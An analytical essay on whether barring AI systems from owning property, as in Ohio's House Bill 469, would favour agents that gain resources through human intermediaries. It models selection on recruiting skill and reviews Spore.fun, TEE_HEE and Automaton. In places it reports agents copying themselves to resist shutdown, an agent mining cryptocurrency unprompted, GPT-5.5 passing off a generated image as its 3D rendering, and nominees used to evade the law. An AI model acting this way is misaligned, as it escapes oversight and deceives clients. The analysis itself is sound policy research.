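# Would barring AI from owning assets favour AI that works through people?

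## The question, and a simple model of selection

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It browses the web, writes and runs code, and buys services from other programs. This costs money, because the model runs on computers that somebody owns and rents out. Truth Terminal, for example, is a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and it relies on its maker to hold its money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes today's ordinary agent as bound to a human sponsor who supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The paper adds that an agent has great difficulty using a bank because it has no identity as a natural person. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids the need for a bank, since whoever has the cryptographic key controls the funds. But holding the key does not give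 legal title, and courts do not treat software as a legal actor.

A human intermediary is a person an AI system uses to do or hold something it cannot do or hold itself. A nominee is a human intermediary who holds legal title to an asset while someone or something else decides how to use it.

Legislators in several places have proposed or passed laws that would make this dependence a legal requirement. Ohio's House Bill 469, for example, would bar AI systems from owning property. Such a law creates a financial disability, meaning a legal rule that stops a class of actors from owning assets, holding accounts or making payments in their own name. The argument for it is that an agent with money can buy computing power to run more copies of itself, which can then earn more, and that a ban would break this loop. The worry is that an agent can also get resources by persuading people to hold funds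 for it, work for it or campaign on its behalf, all of which would remain legal.

Does a ban remove the advantage that wealth gives one AI system over another, or does it shift that advantage to systems that are good at working through people? If it shifts the advantage, are the traits it favours more dangerous than the ones it suppresses? The first question is about selection, and it needs at least a rough answer before the second can be addressed.

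### Selection without biology

Selection is the process by which variants that get more copies, funding or running time become more common. It does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it in 1970: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies these conditions to AI.

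AI systems already meet the condition of variation, because firms and users adapt the same base model to different jobs, with different goals and restrictions. Inheritance is looser than in animals, and Hendrycks argues that it does not require reproduction. A developer can copy a system, customise an older version, or train a new one with the data and methods that worked last time, and in each case the new system resembles the old. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) recasts the inheritance requirement as a limit on the rate of change, so variants must differ, but only within bounds. Success is also unequal, since people adopt some systems and abandon others, and competitors imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks gives the example of firms that copied TikTok's short clips because the clips held users' attention.

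Fitness here means how much copying, funding and running time a variant gets relative to others. Nobody has a census of AI copies, so we need a stand-in, and resources are the natural one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a similar "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an AI needs money and energy whatever it is trying to do, and cannot run without computing power. They expect that AI-run companies that squander their resources would run out of money and compute and "die". Resources are an imperfect stand-in, because a system with a rich and indifferent owner may have plenty of them and never be copied. Over many systems and a long period, though, the ones that bring in more resources should tend to be the ones that last.

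### Who does the selecting

Unlike in natural selection, several parties choose which AI systems keep running, and they choose on different grounds. Developers keep the version that scores best on their tests. Users stay with the chatbot they like or find useful, though Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can have the same effect. Funders pay for projects that look promising or have caught the public's interest. An agent that controls its own money can also influence what runs. If it rents a second server and starts a copy there, it increases its own share of the running systems without anyone else choosing it.

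A ban on owning assets acts directly on the last of these and only indirectly on the others. How much that matters depends on how firmly people control AI, which is disputed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in 2026 of AI that evolves out of human control. Boudry replied in the same journal that AI is domesticated, not feral, and so not yet a Darwinian threat. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mention the dispute and approach it with a mathematical model in which agents produce variants of themselves, score them with an evaluator and keep the best. This speeds up adaptation, but if the evaluator has the wrong target, more search only leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured scores improve. Natural selection depends on which lineages actually grow, so it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

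That result implies that the effect of a ban on AI property depends on how agents are selected. A developer who tests agents for accurate bookkeeping and retires the ones that fail is selecting for bookkeeping, and a law about bank accounts doesn't change the test. Once agents are selected by realised outcomes, the population drifts toward whatever brings in resources. If charm brings in resources, "correction" means more charm, whether or not anyone wanted it.

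None of this requires an AI that wants to spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that rules out such a motive. Twenty agents, all running the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), worked on the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with a prompt that a language model had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents were never told the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory between rounds.

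In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost about 209 units a round, and its lineage died out. By the final round, average output had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent remaining at the end descended from a single founder.

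The experiment is small and artificial, with one model, one kind of task and no trading between agents. In a comparison group where removals were random, accuracy also moved, from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting step may favour longer and more careful prompts. That bias would work against the collapse in the token market, which makes the collapse more convincing. The experiment did show that changing the payment rule can change what kind of agent survives without any agent being aware of it, and a financial disability also changes the payment rule.

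### Three ways of getting resources

A little arithmetic shows what such a change might do to recruiting. Let W be the resources that a system obtains in one round, on a scale that lumps together money, computing power and people's effort. Let m be its earning skill and h its recruiting skill, which is how good it is at getting people to act, hold assets or speak for it, by pay or by persuasion. Let s be what the deployer (the person or firm that runs the system) supplies regardless. Finally, let e be the share of the system's own income that a ban removes, from 0 for no ban to 1 for a ban that nobody evades. Then

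selection on recruiting = (1/W) × (change in W per unit of h).

Biologists call this quantity a selection gradient. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives it in the same form, with average fitness in place of W. The formula divides by W because selection works on shares, so an extra unit of resources is a larger advantage when competitors have little than when they have a lot.

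Suppose to begin with that earning money and recruiting people each bring resources on their own. An agent sells code, say, and some people also lend it computers because they like it. These are *separate routes*, and

W = s + (1 − e)m + h.

An agent with no support from its deployer (s = 0), with m = 12 and h = 4, obtains 16 units of resources without a ban and only the 4 that people give it under a complete ban. One more unit of recruiting skill brings one more unit of resources in both cases, so the absolute return to recruiting is the same, but the relative return rises from 1/16 (about 0.06) to 1/4 (0.25).

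Suppose two variants start in equal numbers, one with h = 4 and the other with h = 5, and each multiplies in proportion to what it obtains. Without the ban, the better recruiter gets 17 units and the other gets 16, so after ten rounds the better recruiter makes up about 65 per cent of the population. With the ban, it gets 5 units and the other gets 4, and its share after ten rounds is about 90 per cent.

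The ban's effect depends heavily on s. If the deployer supplied 100 units, the ban would cut W only from 116 to 104, and selection on recruiting would stay close to 0.01 throughout. Barring an agent from owning assets has very little effect when its owner pays for everything, and according to Qu and colleagues, that is still the usual arrangement.

Now suppose that the money itself comes from winning people over, as with a companion chatbot that lives on its admirers' gifts. Call this *earning through recruiting*. Skill at earning and skill at recruiting multiply each other:

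W = s + (1 − e)mh.

With s = 4, m = 3 and h = 4, the agent again obtains 16 units before the ban and 4 after it. Before the ban, an extra unit of recruiting skill adds 3 units of income, so selection on recruiting is 3/16, or 0.19. After the ban that income is gone, so the extra skill adds nothing and selection on recruiting falls to 0. In this case the ban does what its supporters hope and more, because it removes the reward for recruiting skill as well as the reward for commerce.

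The third possibility is that people were irrelevant until the law made them necessary. An agent trades on its own account through a wallet that it controls, and nobody's goodwill affects the result: W = s + m. After the ban its income is usable only through a person, who becomes a *required holder*. Let the share that gets through be h/10, so that a system with recruiting skill 4 can use 40 per cent of its income and one with skill 10 can use all of it. Then

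W = s + m·h/10.

With s = 4, m = 12 and h = 4, the ban cuts the agent's resources from 16 to 8.8. Selection on recruiting rises from 0 to 1.2/8.8, or 0.14, because skill at dealing with people, which made no difference to this agent before, now earns it money with every added unit.

| Case | Resources W, before → after | Selection on recruiting | Selection on earning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 16 → 4 | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0 |
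| Earning through recruiting | 16 → 4 | 0.19 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 |
| Required holder | 16 → 8.8 | 0 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

Selection on recruiting rises whenever the ban cuts total resources by a larger proportion than it cuts the return to recruiting. Whether a ban removes an advantage or redirects it therefore depends on where a system's income comes from and on whether the law leaves a person as gatekeeper. As the last column shows, selection on earning hardly weakens under a required holder, because money is still worth having. Such a law keeps most of the existing pressure to earn and adds pressure to recruit.

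The ban makes the systems poorer in all three cases, which counts in its favour. Qu and colleagues state that an agent can fund itself only if its expected revenue at least covers the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose those costs come to 5 units a round. Before the ban, every agent in the table covers them comfortably. After it, the agents with separate routes and the agents that earned through recruiting obtain 4 and cannot keep going, while the agent with a required holder still has a surplus. There may then be fewer recruiting systems, even where the survivors recruit better. With separate routes, an agent with h = 4 cannot cover its costs and one with h = 5 just breaks even, so a small difference in skill determines which of them survives.

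The reassuring case is less secure than it looks in the table. It assumes that admirers who can no longer pay the chatbot don't support it in any other way. If an admirer can instead keep the money in a personal account and spend it as the chatbot suggests, then recruiting skill helps the chatbot both attract gifts and find someone to hold them. With the same h/10 rule for what gets through, W after the ban is s + mh × h/10, which is again 8.8, and selection on recruiting is 2.4/8.8, or 0.27, up from 0.19 before the ban. Whether a law restricts nominees may therefore matter more than how strictly it treats the AI system itself.

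### Traits that travel together

Selection can act on a trait without causing it to evolve, because the trait may not be inherited. If a chatbot wins people over only because a gifted employee writes its posts, copying the chatbot does not copy the employee's talent. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a way to measure selection on several traits at once. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, considers separating selection from inheritance to be their lasting legacy.

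Where traits do pass on, the link between selection and change is the breeder's equation. For recruiting skill, with earning skill as the second trait, it reads

response in h = (heritable variance of h × selection on h) + (heritable covariance of h and m × selection on m).

The response is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The second term means that selection on one trait can also move another trait that tends to come with it. LibreTexts illustrates this with Darwin's finches. Researchers measured 634 medium ground finches in 1976, and only 15 per cent survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds with deeper and, if anything, slightly shorter bills. But bills in the next generation were longer, averaging 10.95 against 10.63 before, because heavy, deep-billed birds tend to have long bills too.

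The same may well hold for earning and recruiting, since writing a good sales pitch and talking someone into a favour take similar skills, and a more capable language model is probably better at both. In the required-holder case, with a variance of 1 for each trait and a correlation of 0.5 between them, selection before the ban is 0 on recruiting and 0.06 on earning. Half of the selection on earning carries over, so recruiting skill rises by 0.03 a generation though it earns nothing. After the ban, recruiting skill rises by 0.14 plus half of 0.05, or 0.16, about five times as fast. Earning skill also improves faster, by 0.11 a generation against 0.06, because selection on recruiting now raises it too. On these numbers, a law against AI wealth would leave AI systems poorer but improving faster at making money than before.

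With separate routes, the correlation has a similar effect. After a complete ban, earning skill brings nothing, but it still rises by 0.125 a generation, compared with 0.09 before the ban. If the correlation were negative, so that good recruiters tended to be poor earners, both traits would rise more slowly. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption.

There is some evidence that language models have strong correlations of this kind between traits nobody linked on purpose. Across the 1,751 agents in their arithmetic market, Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the number of tokens an agent wrote and its accuracy. Nobody rewarded the agents in the token market for being wrong. They became wrong because the working-out that made answers right also made them long. The researchers chose this pair of traits because the link was already well known, and they expect other links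 to be harder to foresee.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas represent people only by a number for how well a system wins them over. Real people get suspicious, ask for more money, lose interest, or steal the funds they hold. As systems that recruit people multiply, they would also compete for a limited supply of willing helpers, and the return to recruiting would fall. LibreTexts notes that the gradient formula holds only when fitness does not depend on how common a trait is, so it would fail under this competition.

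The model represents enforcement only as e, and a complete ban (e = 1) is an idealisation. If a tenth of agents evaded the law, selection would favour evasion, a trait the formulas leave out. Penalties on nominees would reduce the share of income that reaches the systems using them. All those systems would be poorer, but the few that could still find willing nominees might have a larger advantage.

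The model also doesn't show how fast selection acts, because its gradients describe one generation, which might be a week of copying or a year of product releases. Lo and Zhao prove that when selection only spreads existing behaviours, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, but that learning and deliberate search shorten the wait. If few agents today are good at recruiting, a ban might have little visible effect for some time unless developers or the agents themselves try to develop that skill.

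Developers may also do the reverse by training their models not to ask users for money or favours, testing whether they do, and withdrawing those that do. This would lower h directly, whatever the property rules. How far companies will go when recruiting benefits them depends on their incentives, which the formulas take as given.

The particular numbers mean little because they come from values of m, h and s chosen for convenience. Other values would change the sizes but, as long as the ban is complete, not the direction of change in each case. Svensson reports that Lande and Arnold found gradients of between 0.27 and 0.52 in strength for body size in sparrows after a winter storm, and up to 0.74 for wing length in a species of bug, and that biologists at the time thought these surprisingly strong. The 0.25 and 0.14 that a ban produces above are smaller, though selection on AI systems may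 not be comparable to selection on animals.

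## Agents that pay their own running costs

The effect of a ban on AI property depends on how much AI systems benefit from having money today. If few agents earn enough to stay running, a ban would take little advantage away from them. The strongest reason for a ban is the kind of agent that Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign, which they define as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without continuing human participation.

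Such an agent needs four properties. It works without anyone watching in real time. It obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to run without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between computer systems, so no single party can easily stop it. It changes its methods when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues arrange these properties in four ascending levels. Level 1 is today's ordinary agent, which runs only while a sponsor supports it. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and covers its own costs, but it still depends on one host, and shutting down that host stops it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent spends money on copies of itself, so that others can keep running when one stops. A Level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code, and keeps running even if its developer loses interest. A ban on AI property would affect the step from Level 1 to Level 2. The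 higher levels depend on that step, because an agent without funds cannot rent a second server unless someone else pays.

An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets the break-even condition, meaning that its expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, covers its running costs. Those costs include failed attempts, because the agent pays for computing whether or not a client accepts the result.

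The profits could go into a separate wallet for each copy, a shared wallet that the developer set up, or private wallets from which each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. A ban would change little in those cases, because the developer already has a claim on the money and could hold all of it.

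### What an agent can earn

No agent has yet reached Level 4, and Qu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak earning power. Their main evidence is a success rate of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

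That figure is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier put Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent. The two scores probably differ because the test was interrupted. ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that American export controls stopped the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the rest. A score of 15.8 per cent would fit 38 successes out of 240.

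The test gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the drafts until it accepted one or the budget ran out. A self-funded agent would have to pay for all of this. It would also have to find the client, agree a price and collect the money, which the index doesn't measure.

The jobs may be getting scarcer too. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Clients who once paid for a short translation or a poster now do the work themselves with a chatbot. Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. Contracts for generative AI and creative work rose by 90 per cent in the first quarter, but the average contract paid 13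 per cent less. There is some demand for larger jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had bigger budgets and more hours. But an agent that sells small pieces of writing still competes with the chatbots its customers subscribe to.

### A weekly budget

The index provides rough numbers for the break-even condition. According to The Decoder, the 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on the model at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Suppose an agent attempts one project a day, always spends up to the cap, and is paid $600 if its work matches the professional's and nothing otherwise.

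| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per week | Model costs per week, at the cap | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $263 | $350 | −$87 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $350 | $350 | $0 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $664 | $1,050 | −$386 |

The model that does the best work loses the most money. About six of its seven projects each week earn nothing, and each costs as much as the one that succeeds. The table overstates the losses because the Center chose spending caps that most projects would not reach. Fable 5 would cover its model costs if they averaged $95 a project. But the table leaves out servers, tools, transaction fees and the platform's commission.

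It also assumes that the projects the models completed successfully were worth as much as those they failed. If the models succeeded mostly on the cheap projects, revenue would be lower. The Center found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, which is somewhat reassuring.

The figures are different for a cheap model. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax's claim that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week without pause. They also cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Together, these figures would leave about $32 for everything else. But they come from different systems, and from people with a reason to report good results. A second agent publishing another 2,000 posts would also probably not earn another $200.

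Qu and colleagues respond to this kind of pessimism by arguing that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, because it could take only the jobs it does well. In the example above, an agent that succeeded on one job in three would earn an average of $200 per attempt, more than enough to cover Fable 5's cap. But it is hard to know in advance which jobs an agent will do well, and the Center found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

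### Spore.fun

The cryptocurrency company Phala Network launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a contest in which AI agents would earn money, breed or go extinct. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the contest for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing transactions and interviewing the developers.

Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on public attention, and paid for its server out of the proceeds. When the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created offspring with small random changes to settings such as how often they posted. An agent that didn't reach the threshold within a set time, for instance 14 days, shut down. Holders of the parent's coin could vote on the offspring's traits, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

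Six days in, the crypto writer 0xjs put the original agent's coin at $40 million and the agent's own holdings at $4.3 million. These were paper values, because the agent could not have sold that much of its own coin without driving the price down. By 18 May 2025 the coin was worth $1.1 million and the agent's wallet held $114,072, both down about 97 per cent.

The software copied any agent whose wealth passed the threshold. It made two copies in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 all thirteen had stopped and only the original was still running.

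It is much less clear that the agents' own traits affected which of them became rich. Hu and Rong report that the coins of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, drew large sums almost immediately, and conclude that public attention can outweigh the fitness rules in the code. The two had the same code, and neither had had time to show what it could do. They probably inherited their parent's fame, and money attracted that way does little to select for other traits.

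The agents also relied on human help. Their income came from speculators, and they rented their servers from Phala, the company behind the experiment. When trading bots began buying up each new coin before ordinary buyers could, they wiped out a whole generation of agents, and the developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice.

The original agent posted 16,268 replies to other accounts, about 95 per cent of its posts. Its income came from holding people's attention, so it is a real example of earning through recruiting.

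### TEE_HEE

Nous Research, an AI company, and the cryptocurrency group Flashbots built TEE_HEE to address the suspicion that people secretly write chatbots' social-media posts. The team placed the password to an X account and the key to an Ethereum wallet inside a sealed part of a processor that they could not read. For seven days, only the software could use either. The team then got the credentials back, and they could "pull the power plug" on the machine at any time.

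TEE_HEE posted every half hour. Hu and Rong describe it as a showcase of economic self-sustainability, but Nous Research reports no earnings, denies any link to a coin, and describes no arrangement for the wallet to pay for the server or the language model, so the makers presumably paid for both. Copying the agent did not depend on its wealth either, because the team published the code and anyone who liked the project could run another. TEE_HEE shows that an agent can have sole control of money for a week, but it is not evidence that the agent can earn any.

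### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, a program released in 2026, comes closest to an agent that runs only while it can pay. Each copy starts with a wallet and an instruction from its creator, and buys its computing from the company's own service, Conway Cloud. It uses a leading model while it has plenty of credit, switches to a cheaper one as its balance falls, then cuts its activity to a minimum while it looks for income, and stops when the balance reaches zero. A copy that does well creates another, gives it starting money and writes its instructions.

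At least as designed, this is almost purely selection by wealth. Its results are hard to establish. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which the founder claimed that thousands of agents were running and that they used up $1,000 server credits within minutes while competing for revenue on prediction markets and software platforms. Nobody has verified this, and using up credits only means spending money that somebody else provided. Conway Research advertises an AI that needs no human operator, but its software includes a command that lets the creator top up the agent's balance.

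The accounts published by agents or their owners are modest. Tiphis, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, writes in the voice of an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. Another agent's blog, samiopenlife, has a post titled *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, which works out to about 210 spent and a little over 4 earned each week. The blog describes 45 articles, a small site where agents comment on one another's work, and a conference paper, and says none of them earns money directly. If the account is accurate, an agent that could not cover its costs responded by looking for readers, in the hope that an audience would let it earn money later.

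Conway Research's rules for its agents forbid fraud and spam and require an agent to stop running rather than harm anyone. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that illegal or borderline work pays better. An agent that refused such work would have less to spend on copies, so selection would put pressure on those rules. Such pressure can also arise without a market. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent under development at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

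### A wallet and an off switch

Some researchers think projects like these misunderstand what a wallet does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. The survey distinguishes intelligence autonomy, where an agent acts on what it perceives and learns, from execution autonomy, where others cannot easily tamper with it or stop it. A wallet provides neither. It lets software make payments without a person approving each one, which ordinary financial systems also allow, and whoever runs the server can still turn the software off.

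The cases above support this. TEE_HEE's makers could shut it down, and Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch. X limited Spore.fun's agents to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend them, which would have cut them off from the people who bought their coins.

The objection holds for control, but selection by wealth does not require autonomy. Someone who pays $168 a week for an agent has much more reason to shut it down than someone whose agent covers its own costs. The off switch works equally well on both agents, but people will use it less often on those that cover their costs, so those agents will become more common. The objection is also weaker for agents at Level 3 and above, whose copies run in several places. None of the projects described here has clearly reached Level 3, though Allen and colleagues include unstoppable agents among the dangers that need research.

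A more awkward problem for a ban is that the person who can switch an agent off can usually hold its money too. An operator who likes what the agent earns could take the income in their own name and keep paying for the server.

### Wealth against developers and customers

If the blog's figures are right, the agent's earnings covered about 2 per cent of its costs and somebody else paid the rest. Doubling those earnings would have increased its resources by 2 per cent, while losing the sponsor would have removed nearly all of them. For an agent in that position, selection by wealth is very weak and what matters is keeping the sponsor.

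Spore.fun's original agent is the exception. At a dollar an hour, its $114,072 would keep it running for about 13 years without further income, if its coins kept their value and nobody shut it down. But its wealth came from a burst of speculation in its first weeks, and that kind of luck is hard to pass on. Agents also lose fortunes by accident. Marino and Juels describe one that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that lost $100,000 to an attacker. The more an agent's wealth depends on chance, the less wealth selects for skill at earning.

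Developers have far more influence. Hu and Rong note that all of Spore.fun's agents used the same language model, and Automaton's agents choose among models that AI companies sell. A rich agent can pass on its instructions, memory and code, but its abilities come from a company that chose the model for reasons unrelated to the agent's wealth. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year because companies released better models and researchers gave them better tools, with no contribution from any lineage of wealthy agents.

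Customers also select agents, and not always for good work. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tested passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, because spotting a fake like this means opening the 3D file and checking it. A busy client might not do that either. Every AI system that companies sell is under this pressure to produce work that looks finished, whether the AI or a person owns the money.

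The balance could shift quickly, because the freelance budget is already close to break-even. If a week of Fable 5's projects cost half as much as the cap allows, the agent in the table would go from losing $386 a week to making $139, before servers and fees. In about four weeks, it could save enough to pay for a second agent's first week of projects.

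## Ohio's House Bill 469 and other laws that bar AI from owning property

Most of the agents described so far had a person behind them who could have held their money. House Bill 469 would make that arrangement law in Ohio. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican chair of the Ohio House's Technology and Innovation Committee, introduced the bill in September 2025. It became known for its ban on marrying an AI, but its clauses on property, company office and liability would do more to change how agents get resources.

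### What the bill provides

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and that produces its outputs by computation of almost any kind. *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, objected that spellcheck and GPS navigation would fit this definition. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, made a similar complaint. Such a wide definition matters more in a clause about property than in one about marriage, because ordinary software already pays wages and trades shares.

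The bill defines a "person" as a human being or any entity with legal personhood in Ohio, which includes companies but never an AI system. It defines an "owner" as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system. On this wording, someone who starts an agent on a rented server is an owner, and so is whoever wrote the agent.

Section 1357.02 denies AI systems every form of legal personhood and declares them nonsentient for all purposes of state law. Section 1357.04 bars them from serving as an officer, director or manager, or in any similar role, in a company or partnership, and voids any such appointment. A human director could still ask an AI what to do and follow its advice every time.

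Under section 1357.05, the property clause, the law may not treat an AI system as "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. This covers cryptocurrency wallets like those of Spore.fun and Automaton. The clause also attributes all assets that an AI system generates or manages, or that are "otherwise associated" with it, to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation.

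Those could be three different parties, such as a company that wrote an agent, a hobbyist who deployed it and a friend of the hobbyist who keeps it running, and the clause gives no order of priority among them. Read literally, the clause is also much too broad, because it would attribute the savings that an automated investment service manages for its customers to the firm that runs the service. Courts are unlikely to accept that result, but they would have to read a limit into the text to avoid it.

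Liability also falls on people and companies, and an AI system cannot bear it. The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system is responsible for any harm it causes, even through misuse. Developers and manufacturers are liable for harmful defects in design, construction or instructions, but ordinarily not for what users do. Owners must keep proper oversight of systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and advertising a system as "aligned" does not excuse them. To hold a parent company liable for its AI subsidiary, a claimant must show, for example, that someone deliberately left the subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.

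The bill has stalled in committee, with three hearings, all in October and November 2025, and no vote, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. Claggett promised amendments to narrow the definition of AI. After the November 2026 election, he said that none of the eight AI bills in his committee, including the ban on AI marriage, was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers have until mid-December, and a bill that fails to pass by the end of the two-year session has to start again.

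### The word "controlling"

If the bill stopped AI systems from controlling property in practice, nominees would be no use to an agent, because it could not direct the money they held for it. Fox News gave roughly the impression that the bill would do this when it reported, in *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, that AI systems would not be able to manage bank accounts.

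The wording supports a weaker reading. The clause bars the law from *recognising* AI systems as entities capable of controlling property, which denies them a legal status but does not forbid anyone to let software decide how to spend money. Claggett's clause on company office is stricter, because it says AI systems may not "serve" as directors. The second half of the property clause also implies that AI systems will go on managing assets, because it assigns those assets to someone. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Austin Strohacker of the Legislative Service Commission, the office that explains bills to Ohio's lawmakers, lists "controller" beside owner and title holder as a status that an AI system may not have. And if the clause did ban AI systems from controlling property in practice, the bill's definition of AI would make payroll software unlawful.

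To close the gap, a legislature would have to regulate the people, for instance by forbidding anyone to hold assets on an AI system's instructions without reviewing each payment. House Bill 469's closest provision is the duty of oversight, but neglecting it may only amount to negligence, which matters once someone has suffered harm. If an owner approves every payment without reading it and the agent spends the money on another server, the owner has harmed nobody in particular.

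Enforcement has the same weakness. The bill creates no agency, fine or crime for breaches of the property clause, and Meeker (2025), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expects no direct fiscal effect on the state, which fits a law that nobody has the job of enforcing. The clause would operate when someone, perhaps a creditor or an injured customer, brought a claim to court and a judge refused to treat the AI as owner. Even then, a judgment about who owns a cryptocurrency wallet does not move the coins if nobody has the key, as was true of TEE_HEE for a week. The court could order the responsible person to pay out of other funds if someone could identify that person and Ohio law applied.

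### What the bill does to selection

On the weaker reading, House Bill 469 creates the required-holder case, in which an agent's money can be used only through a person or a company that people run. Skill at recruiting people then helps the agent to the extent that it has to win its holder over. But the bill's attribution clause assigns that role to someone who already chose to build or run the agent.

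This weakens the effect. In the earlier example, a holder let through 40 per cent of the agent's earnings, which left it with 8.8 units. If the owner reinvests that 40 per cent purely because the agent is profitable, the agent still has 8.8 units, but extra recruiting skill adds nothing. If a quarter of the owner's decision depends on liking the agent, selection on recruiting is 0.03, compared with 0.14 when the whole decision does. Selection on earning stays at about 0.05 in both cases. The bill would therefore probably change little for an ordinary commercial agent, since the firm that runs it usually holds the money already.

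The bill could change more for agents with admirers. It doesn't require the responsible person to keep the money, so a developer could pass it to a follower the agent had won over. Admirers can also spend their own savings on an agent's running costs. The bill's phrase "otherwise associated" might cover those savings, but the clause would then give an admirer's money to the developer, which legislators are unlikely to intend.

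Liability makes holding an agent's assets riskier, so cautious people will either decline or watch the agent closely. That is a point in the bill's favour, because an owner who has to pay for an agent's frauds has a good reason to shut it down. But a person with no savings has little to fear from a lawsuit, and the bill's rule for deliberately underfunded subsidiaries has no equivalent for individuals without money. An agent that is good at finding such people, or at reassuring nervous ones, would benefit from the liability rules.

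### Bills in other states

Ohio's bill belongs to a group that three researchers documented in 2026. Their summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022, many with nearly identical text. Four have passed. The main difference for AI wealth is whether a bill only denies AI legal personhood or also expressly bars it from owning property. The best-known examples are these:

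| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Denies personhood | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Denies personhood | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| South Carolina, Washington | Deny personhood | Pending as of June 2026 |
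| Missouri (HB 1462) | Also bars ownership | Not enacted |
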